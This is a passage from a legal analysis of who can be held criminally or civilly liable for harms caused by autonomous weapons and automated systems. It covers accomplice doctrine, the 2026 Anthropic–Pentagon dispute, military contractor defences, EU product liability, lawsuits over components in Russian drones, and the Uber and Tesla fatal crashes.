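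The lists and recorders would be useful under any legal theory. The rest of the proposal is less convincing, partly because the obstacle Winter saw in accomplice liability had largely disappeared outside the International Criminal Court by the time he wrote. The Taylor and Šainović rulings had already rejected specific direction.

The first component is also much harder to satisfy than Winter suggests. He acknowledges that the plan itself must be criminal, and that a lawful plan gone wrong is not enough. Yet the military programmers he describes share with the army the purpose of preparing to fight enemy forces, which is usually lawful. The developer with the one-in-five error rate has joined a project to build a weapon, not a criminal plan. Winter's theory would usefully cover programmers who knowingly help an army use drones to drive a population from its land, if a drone then kills some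 of the people fleeing, but that isn't the case that most worries people about autonomous weapons.

The second component raises the same difficulty as accomplice liability. Winter accepts that the case against the developer fails unless the court first establishes the guilt of the person who used the weapon. The doctrine is therefore hardest to apply in the cases for which he most wants it, where the commander did not intend or foresee what the machine did.

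Other objections concern fairness. Daniele Amoroso and Benedetta Giordano consider the standard "very close to a criterion of 'guilt by association'", and point out that accepting some risk to civilians is not in itself unlawful in war. Winter answers that the other four components limit the doctrine, and that international courts have convicted too few people, not too many. But a low number of convictions is a poor reason to make it easier to convict a particular programmer. His presumption against military programmers is also troubling, since the accused would have to disprove part of the charge.

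Another critic, the lawyer Mohamed Badar, finds it perverse that convicting an accomplice requires proof of more knowledge than convicting someone under the extended form of joint criminal enterprise. Winter replies that aiding a crime is the more serious offence and so deserves the higher threshold. But in practice the tribunal treated aiding as less serious. In 2004 its appeals judges set aside the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić's conviction for genocide as a member of such an enterprise, convicted him of aiding genocide instead, and cut his sentence from 46 years to 35.

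Several courts have rejected the extended form or something close to it. Winter notes that the International Criminal Court does not accept it. In 2010 the pre-trial judges of the UN-backed Khmer Rouge tribunal in Cambodia decided that the post-war trials did not support it, and the tribunal's highest chamber later agreed. The British Supreme Court abandoned a similar rule in English law in 2016, holding that foreseeing another person's crime is evidence of an intention to help with it but does not replace that intention. A prosecutor who charged a programmer under Winter's theory would therefore have to find a court that still accepts the extended form and persuade it with an argument that other courts have rejected.

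Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, is more cautious. He expects individual guilt to be hard to establish except in extreme cases, and wants rules of responsibility for states and arms manufacturers to supplement criminal trials. That seems better than stretching the doctrine of accomplice liability.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Winter would presume that a commercial programmer cannot foresee war crimes, which is sensible for somebody who writes antivirus software but less so for a company that negotiates directly with a defence department about autonomous weapons. In 2026 such negotiations between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War) ended in court. Nobody accused the company of helping with a war crime, but the court records contain unusually detailed evidence of what the supplier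 of a general-purpose model knows and controls.

American defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the defence department asked for a contract that permitted all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

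Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, he said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the department's demand.

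The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, saw the limits as an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, later said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. On 27 February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. In an April order, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses had prompted the designation.

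The department relied on two separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company brought two cases. It has since won one and lost the other. On 27 August the judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that the designation under the first statute was illegal. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude presented a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

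The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering "all options, including further review" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

### Do limits on use protect the supplier?

A clause that forbids autonomous warfare helps the supplier under tests that depend on the supplier's aim. If an army breaks the clause and uses the model to select human targets, the supplier can hardly have directed its help at those attacks or sold the model in order to facilitate them. The clause helps much less under a knowledge test. Van Anraat would not have escaped liability by writing "not for weapons" on his invoices while continuing to ship after Halabja.

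The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. A monitoring tool records risk scores on the military version, but Anthropic cannot read them and the tool cannot intervene. The department first justified the designation partly by the danger that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but later retreated from this argument. On these facts, the company has almost no control over a particular attack and might never learn that somebody had broken its terms.

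The company has much more control before delivery. It trains the model, decides what the model will refuse to do and can decline to supply the next version. This control concerned the majority in Washington. According to Huamani, the judges thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorized. The two courts disagreed about whether the fear was justified, but even by its own account, the company controls design and supply. Drosihn was acquitted because he could not stop the sales, but a company that can refuse a contract worth up to $200 million plainly has that power.

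Use limits therefore show control over the supply of the model, but not over the attack. That is enough to make the supplier's knowledge important, and Anthropic's warnings could count against it. It has told the department in writing that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. If it learned that the military was using Claude this way and unlawfully killing civilians, and kept supplying new models, a prosecutor could quote those warnings. A competitor that had never tested its model for such work would have left no similar record. The law on accomplices can therefore penalise the more careful company, which is another reason to require all suppliers to test their models.

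Approving uses one at a time would be riskier for a supplier than a general prohibition. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders told officials to call in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two limits. He described this as an "approval role" in operations. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restrictions beyond its usage policies. But a company that did approve a specific autonomous strike by phone would know about the strike and would have deliberately helped with it. Even the judges who acquitted Perišić might have found specific direction in such a case.

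Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a customer dissatisfied with a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth had already told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Another vendor is free to take over the work without setting limits on its model's use, and commits no crime by selling the model for lawful uses. But if it later learns that its model is being used to help commit war crimes, it cannot defend itself by arguing that the Pentagon would have found another supplier.

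## Suing the manufacturer: Iran Air Flight 655 and the defences of military contractors

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives of the dead sued the US government for the crew's mistake, and the companies that built the ship's computerised air defence system, Aegis, for designing it badly. They lost both claims. A civil lawsuit ought to be an easier way to hold a manufacturer responsible than a prosecution, because the plaintiff does not have to prove that an engineer intended a crime or knew of one. But American courts have given military contractors defences that ordinary manufacturers do not have.

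### The claims over Flight 655

The United States was protecting tankers in the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. According to *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, the USS Vincennes sent a helicopter to investigate Iranian gunboats. The helicopter reportedly came under fire, and the ship entered Iranian waters and fired on the boats. Minutes later, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilian and military aircraft. The Vincennes crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and shot it down.

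People, not an autonomous weapon, decided to fire. But the relatives blamed the misidentification partly on defects in Aegis, and victims of an autonomous weapon would probably make a similar argument. In a parallel case in the U.S. District Court, *Nejad v. United States*, families of four passengers sued the government and 12 defence contractors.

The defendants in Koohi first argued that courts should not hear such a case because the conduct of war is a political matter. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that American judges had reviewed military decisions before, including the navy's seizure of two Spanish fishing boats in 1898, and that an award of money would not interfere with operations.

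The claim against the government failed for another reason. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the United States for negligence, but it makes an exception for claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war. Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the Ninth Circuit held that a significant armed conflict was enough. It gave three reasons for the exception:

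- The prospect of a lawsuit makes people more careful, and Congress did not want soldiers to be cautious when combat might call for boldness.
- War harms countless innocent people, so it would make little sense to compensate only the few whose injuries came from negligence.
- Few Americans would want to punish servicemen for harming the enemy's soldiers or civilians while defending their own lives.

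It made no difference how carefully the crew had acted, or "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb".

As private companies, the manufacturers had no such immunity of their own. But the court held that the exception pre-empted the claims against them, meaning that federal law overrode the law the relatives relied on. In its view, neither the United States nor its contractors owed a duty of reasonable care to people the military directed force against. It said that Aegis was meant partly to protect American servicemen, but "surely" not enemy forces or people associated with them. The court applied this reasoning to the passengers because their plane had left a joint military airport, was flying near a combat zone and had not identified itself to the ship as civilian.

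Much of this reasoning does not apply to manufacturers. A sailor under fire may need to be bold, but an engineer with years to design a system should be cautious, and the threat of a lawsuit would encourage that. A judgment against a company also would not punish anyone for defending their own life. The objection to singling out a few victims for compensation applies whoever the defendant is, but it applies equally to most other schemes to compensate civilians in war.

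According to a footnote in the ruling, there would also have been no basis for a negligence claim against the manufacturers if the crew had known that the plane was civilian, presumably because the crew's deliberate choice would then have caused the deaths.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a study of who could be held accountable for fully autonomous weapons, cites another case in which a missile's manufacturer escaped liability after the missile accidentally hit friendly forces on the border between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Because the victims were friendly forces, the idea that nobody owes a duty of care to the enemy cannot explain that result.

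### The government contractor defence

A separate defence applies in peacetime too. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned when his aircraft crashed into the sea during a training exercise. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment when three conditions hold:

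1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about any dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

Congress had already stopped people from suing the government over decisions that involve official discretion. Choosing a weapon's design is such a decision, because it often trades some safety for greater combat effectiveness. If people could sue the manufacturer instead, juries would second-guess the same decision, and contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk. The first two conditions ensure that a government officer, not just the contractor, considered the feature. Without the duty to warn, a manufacturer might keep quiet about a danger for fear of losing the contract.

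The Court gave two examples of the defence's limits. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open, so the manufacturer gets no protection. If a contract for an air conditioner specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can comply with both the contract and a state law that requires a safety feature.

The defence can cover a design that the contractor created itself, as long as officials approved it. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, feared that this approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. Human Rights Watch, however, reads the case law as requiring the military to be actively involved in the design.

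### Applying the defence to a model trained on data

The hatch's design and its specification were both drawings, so a court could compare them. It is harder to say what the government has approved when a weapon's behaviour comes from training. Suppose a contract requires a drone's targeting model to recognise 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and to mark no more than 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as military. These figures are precise, but like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, they specify only a result. The company chooses the training images and decides how certain an identification must be before the drone attacks. If the drone hits a bus because the training images included almost no buses, the company should not be able to use the defence, because no official chose those images.

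The company would have a much better case if officials had inspected the training data, seen the error rate for buses and accepted it because a more cautious model would miss too many troop carriers. Boyle protects this kind of trade-off. The same distinction applies to safeguards. An army that orders a drone without a radio receiver, so that the enemy cannot jam it, has decided against an abort command. But if the contract doesn't mention an abort command, the manufacturer could have added one without breaching the contract.

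In 2015, Human Rights Watch expected most manufacturers to have immunity because armies would almost certainly help design such complex weapons. That is less certain now that armies also buy commercial drones and general-purpose AI models. An official who orders a standard AI model by its version number is in much the same position as one who orders a stock helicopter. But the Pentagon's senior-level reviews of autonomous weapons give contractors useful evidence that officials considered the design.

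A trained model can conform in the sense that every copy is identical to the version that officials approved, or in the sense that it performs as the contract requires. A drone that attacks a bus may conform in the first sense but not the second. Its model might meet the 2 per cent limit on a test range but exceed it in a real town. The drone would then fail to conform in the second sense only if the contract applied the limit to towns.

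If the limit on errors is a percentage, one civilian death does little to prove that the model exceeded it, since even a conforming model makes some mistakes. A claimant would need records from many attacks, which the army and the company hold. A company that retrains the model after approval cannot rely on the approval of the earlier version unless the contract allowed the change. If the drone keeps learning in the field, officials may have approved only its method of learning, not the resulting behaviour.

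The duty to warn covers only dangers that the supplier knows about. A company that finds its model confusing buses with troop carriers must tell the government or lose the defence, but it has nothing to report if it never tests the model on buses. The Court rejected a rule that would have required contractors who helped with a design to warn of its risks and mention safer designs. It did not want to discourage them from helping by making them responsible for finding every defect. Limiting the duty to known dangers was reasonable for a hatch, which an official can check by opening and closing it. With a trained model, the limit rewards companies for not testing, because the most important dangers come to light only if somebody looks for them.

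The warning condition is meant to give officials the information they need to decide, so a company that has an error rate for buses should have to hand over the figure. A statement that the model "may misidentify objects in complex environments" would not serve that purpose, because any supplier could write it and the army would already know it. Anthropic has warned in writing about using Claude for autonomous warfare. A prosecutor might quote that warning against the company, but it could help in a civil case by showing that the company had warned the government.

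### Hencely v. Fluor

Some appeals courts went much further than Boyle and blocked almost any claim against a contractor that worked under military command in combat. The Supreme Court ended this on 22 April 2026, in a case about a suicide bombing. Fluor, a military contractor, was responsible for supervising Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan who worked at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and was secretly a Taliban operative. In November 2016 Nayeb blew himself up near a race on the base, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries.

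The army investigated and found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's supervisors did not properly understand who was supposed to watch Nayeb. They let him borrow tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build the bomb. On the day of the attack, he went undetected for nearly an hour. Hencely sued for negligence, but the lower courts dismissed his claim because it arose from combat.

The U.S. Supreme Court revived the claim by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that *Boyle* protects a contractor when the government directed it to do the very thing the claimant complains about. The army had required Fluor to hire Afghans but, according to Hencely, had not required it to leave them unsupervised. Even if the combat exception can protect contractors, it does so only when the contractor's action can reasonably count as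 the military's own conduct or decision and state law would conflict with that decision. The Court did not decide whether Fluor was liable.

Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, which had vetted Nayeb, known of his Taliban past and let him in anyway. Lawyers might then demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about wartime policy. This problem would be worse in trials over autonomous weapons. A manufacturer accused of training a drone badly would want to show that the commander used it in the wrong place, and the evidence could include target lists and the army's test data.

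The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone Are Not Preempted* explains that the ruling also overrides the tests that other appeals courts had used. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider their risks and prices, as the Court had predicted in Boyle.

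The Ninth Circuit's broad protection for weapon makers, which gave the Aegis manufacturers their victory, now looks doubtful. The crew's decision to fire was plainly the military's own, but a design defect that the navy had neither ordered nor known about was not. The majority in Hencely did not discuss Koohi, however, and Hencely was an American soldier suing over a service contract, not an enemy civilian suing over a weapon. A court could still hold that a manufacturer owes no duty of care to people on the other side of a war, but it would have to find support for that in ordinary negligence law and could not infer it just from the fact that the attack took place in combat.

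Whether a drone manufacturer can be sued now depends in practice on whether it followed instructions. If the army ordered a 30-minute limit on each attack and the company removed it to improve the drone's hit rate, the company can no longer avoid a lawsuit because the drone was used in a war. A company that installed an update without the approval its contract required would be in a similar position. But if the army ordered a drone with no time limit, Boyle still protects the manufacturer, so victims are in the weakest position when the army deliberately bought a weapon that nobody could control.

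### What a victim would have to prove

A claimant who gets past these defences still has to prove that the product was defective. American product liability law recognises three main kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its own design, as when one car in a batch leaves the factory with a faulty steering wheel. It has a design defect if the design carries a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. A seller's failure to warn about a danger can also count as a defect.

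Human Rights Watch argued that victims of autonomous weapons would rarely succeed on any of these grounds. Most would never reach court, because lawsuits are slow and expensive and need technical experts, and a victim may live thousands of miles from the manufacturer. The government might also treat the technology as a state secret.

A manufacturing defect would be hard to show because courts have mostly applied the idea to physical faults, not software. If a car's brakes fail, a court can infer that something was wrong with them, but it cannot infer from a civilian's death that something was wrong with the weapon. The law of war tolerates some civilian deaths in attacks on military targets, so the weapon may have worked as intended.

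Courts use two tests for design defects. The first asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, but American courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for this test. The second weighs the product's risks against its benefits. Human Rights Watch feared that a manufacturer would count the safety of its own side's soldiers as a benefit, although international humanitarian law is concerned with protecting civilians. It also expected claimants to struggle to find a safer weapon for comparison, at least until the technology became common.

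That objection has weakened since 2015. There are now many similar drones, and claimants don't need an entirely different weapon for comparison. They could compare the drone with an earlier version of its software, or with the same drone set to break off an attack when the model's confidence is low. Anyone with access to the model could easily make these comparisons, but claimants would first have to obtain it from the manufacturer.

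Human Rights Watch also doubted that warnings would matter, because everyone knows that weapons are dangerous and a specific warning might be of little use if the weapon's behaviour is unpredictable. This seems too pessimistic. A commander could use a warning that the drone often mistakes buses for troop carriers in towns, though not a warning that anything might happen. The difficulty is that the warning goes to the army and not to the people on the bus, who would have to prove that the commander would have acted differently if warned.

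Finally, courts might think it unfair to blame a company for a weapon custom-made to an expert buyer's specifications. They have rejected claims over custom-built trains and factory equipment for similar reasons. Human Rights Watch is probably right about traditional arms contracts, but this argument does not help a company that sells the same drone to several armies.

Human Rights Watch chose American law because the United States is unusually favourable to claimants, and it doubted that victims would do better elsewhere. In Britain, for example, the Supreme Court let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue the government, but said that high-level policy decisions and decisions "made in the heat of battle" would remain immune. Human Rights Watch also rejected no-fault compensation as a substitute, because paying victims is not the same as holding someone accountable.

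### The European Union's new directive

European law may soon offer a better route. The EU's new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and has no exclusion for weapons, whereas the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. In principle, civilians injured by a drone sold to an EU army could sue its manufacturer under the directive without having to prove negligence. They could also sue the maker of a defective component, such as the targeting software.

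Several provisions address the difficulties that Human Rights Watch described. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They must presume that a product is defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. When judging whether a product is defective, they must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

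A company can defend itself by showing that complying with legal requirements caused the defect. An army's specification probably doesn't count as a legal requirement, because the company was free to refuse the contract. If so, European manufacturers would lack the protection that Boyle gives American ones.

But the directive was written with ordinary products in mind, and its basic test is whether a product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It is unclear how much safety a bystander is entitled to expect from a weapon. A drone built only for export might never be placed on the EU market, and a court might apply the law of the country where the victim lived or died. The directive is most likely to help if a drone injures somebody inside the EU, for example during an exercise.

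### Suits over chips and antennas in Russian weapons

The most active lawsuits over weapon components are against companies that say they never meant to supply a weapon. In December 2025 American and Ukrainian law firms filed five suits against Intel, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics. The suits allege that the companies' hardware was found in Russian and Iranian drones and missiles used against Ukrainian civilians, despite American export controls (Desmarais, 2025). According to The Texas Lawbook, the claimants say the companies had "extensive notice" of this from government agencies, investigators and the press, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it.

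These companies cannot use the government contractor defence, because the United States did not order Russia's missiles. Their lawyers made other arguments to Sidney Fitzwater, a federal judge in Texas, on 19 May 2026. *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026) reports that the lawyer for Texas Instruments concentrated on causation. He argued that the weapons contain chips from many manufacturers, so the claimants must show that these companies' chips were in the particular missiles that hurt them, and got there through misconduct. He also said that the claimants had missed a two-year deadline. The claimants' lawyers replied that people living under bombardment could not be expected to file on time, and that Texas courts have long suspended such deadlines during war.

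Intel's lawyer argued that federal export law pre-empts the claims. This argument has a firmer basis than Fluor's because Congress has legislated on exports, whereas no statute gave Fluor the protection it wanted. But the claimants rely on the same export rules, which they say require companies to know their customers and look for warning signs. If the claimants ask no more of the companies than that, there may be no conflict between state and federal law.

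Fitzwater said he would rule within weeks, but no ruling seems to have been reported by early December.

A second group of Ukrainians sued Ubiquiti, an American maker of networking equipment, in New York on 11 August 2026. They say Russian forces used its long-range radio antennas in drone attacks on civilians. The complaint, DiCello Levitt's *Kovalenko et al. v. Ubiquiti Inc* (2026), includes claims for defective design and negligent entrustment (carelessly putting something dangerous into the wrong hands). Pinsent Masons' *Ukrainians sue US manufacturer over use of tech by Russian drone ‘hunters’* reports that the seven claimants want more than $75 million. Littler's *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War* says the case may be an early sign of more suits against technology companies.

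*Ukrainians sue tech company over use of its equipment by Russian army* reports that the claimants also want the court to make Ubiquiti build a way to remotely disable unauthorised devices in Russia and occupied Ukraine. This would be a form of control by design, but the manufacturer would have that control instead of the user. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk partly because it feared a supplier with that kind of power. A requirement of meaningful human control does not require the manufacturer to have this power, since an abort command available to the commander would be enough.

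None of these suits concerns a weapon that selected its own target. The families of the three people killed at the Zaporizhzhia gas station could show which computer was on board more easily than the Texas claimants, because investigators recovered it. But the Nvidia module seems to have worked as it should. The families' main complaint would be about the Russian software that ran on it, and an American court could not in practice reach the developers.

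### How a control requirement would change a claim

At the hearing in Texas, Fitzwater asked how anyone could know what ordinary care required of a chip company. The claimants' lawyer answered, "Expert testimony and common sense." A control requirement would give courts a more definite standard for autonomous weapons. If the law required safeguards such as an abort command, a claimant could show that one was missing. The required feature would also serve as the safer alternative design, so nobody would need to find a comparable weapon.

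American courts often treat the breach of a safety law as negligence if the law was meant to protect people like the claimant. Under the EU directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the product fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A requirement adopted to protect civilians would weaken the argument that a manufacturer owes them no duty of care. As in a prosecution, the claimant would still have to prove that the missing feature would have prevented the injury.

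The requirement would not by itself lift the American contractor's immunity. If an abort command is missing from a drone, the result depends mainly on what the government ordered and knew:

| What happened | Does the government contractor defence apply? |
|---|---|
| The contract required an abort command, but the company left it out | No, because the drone did not conform |
| The contract did not mention an abort command | Probably not, because the company was free to add one |
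| Officials knew the risks and approved a drone without one | Yes |
| Officials approved it, but the company hid tests showing that the drone ignored its boundary | No, because the company concealed a known danger |

If the Pentagon wrote a control requirement into its contracts, many cases would move from the second row to the first, where Hencely also prevents the company from relying on the combat exception. But officials could restore the defence by granting an exception to the requirement. The draft defence bill's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would leave them plenty of room to do so, because they would have discretion over what is appropriate.

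A law that flatly prohibited drones without an abort command might have a greater effect. The Boyle defence covers choices that officials are entitled to make, and they would not be entitled to approve a prohibited weapon. In Hencely, the U.S. Supreme Court also cited an older rule that protects contractors for carrying out the government's will only if the government had valid authority to give the order. A claimant could argue that no official had authority to order an illegal drone. This is a good argument, but no court seems to have tested it in a case about a weapon, and the government itself would still be immune for its combat activities.

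Congress could settle the matter by stating in the law that victims may sue a manufacturer that breaks the requirement, even if an official approved the design. It could instead bar such suits. The majority in Hencely noted that Congress has already passed a statute protecting contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme from lawsuits, and the makers of autonomous weapons could ask for the same protection.

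## How blame was divided after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez but not Uber.

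The operator of an autonomous weapon may one day be in a similar position, supervising a machine that somebody else designed. Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* compares the two positions and presents the Tempe case as typical of a tendency to hold users responsible rather than programmers.

### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

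| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | It reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
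| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The alarm sounded, and the software planned to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

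Vasquez's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez looked up too late, and the alarm sounded after that.

### Uber's design choices

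The software did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it tracked her for more than four seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it used motorised dummies to train its drivers to watch for jaywalkers.

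Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If braking hard could only reduce the severity of the impact, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually instead. Uber relied on the driver to act during the pause, but the car gave her no signal that the pause had begun.

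The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during tests because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together. In a simulation, Uber's newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Safer designs were therefore possible, though this does not prove Uber could have had all of them ready in March 2018.

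Uber had also weakened its supervision of operators. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. The checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber should have recognized from these violations that its main safeguard was unreliable.

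### Who was charged

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It said the contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their inattention, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax regulation. The board does not assign legal blame, and American law bars claimants from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

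The decision about Uber came eight months before that report. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. On 4 March 2019 that county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". In her letter, she gave no reasons and did not discuss individual engineers or managers. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

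Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed probation, the court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour.

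Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019), so no jury decided whether its design was defective. The driver was easier to blame because she had a single task and a camera recorded her failing to do it. Different people, none of whom was in the car, may have made the decisions about jaywalkers, the braking pause, the Volvo system and the second operator.

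### The Tesla verdict

A jury in Miami divided the blame differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

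On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*). The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, called it the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

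Tesla's marketing made it harder for the company to argue to a jury that everything depended on the driver. The court's pre-trial ruling mentioned a 2016 video in which a Tesla drives itself and viewers learn that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The footage later turned out to be staged.

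In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, and the case still seems to be pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups have asked the court to throw out the award. They object to any duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general made arguments that overlap with a failed state bill to limit such liability, according to Electrek. WLF, a business-friendly legal foundation, attacks the punitive damages in particular in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026), saying Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

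McGee was at least as careless as Vasquez, and the jury gave him most of the blame. But a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, so finding the driver at fault did not clear the manufacturer. A criminal court cannot divide fault this way, and could have convicted both Vasquez and somebody at Uber only if prosecutors had proved a separate case against each.

### Why supervisors stop watching

Psychologists have long known that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails. They become complacent, and their attention drifts. They may also accept the machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers often use the term "automation bias" only for this second problem, though Bo uses it for both.

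People who supervise a machine become more complacent as it improves, because they see fewer failures. The NTSB considered Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of this complacency, but it also called one 26-second look away from the road deliberate. Both descriptions seem right, because she broke a rule she knew and Uber had given her a job that people predictably do badly.

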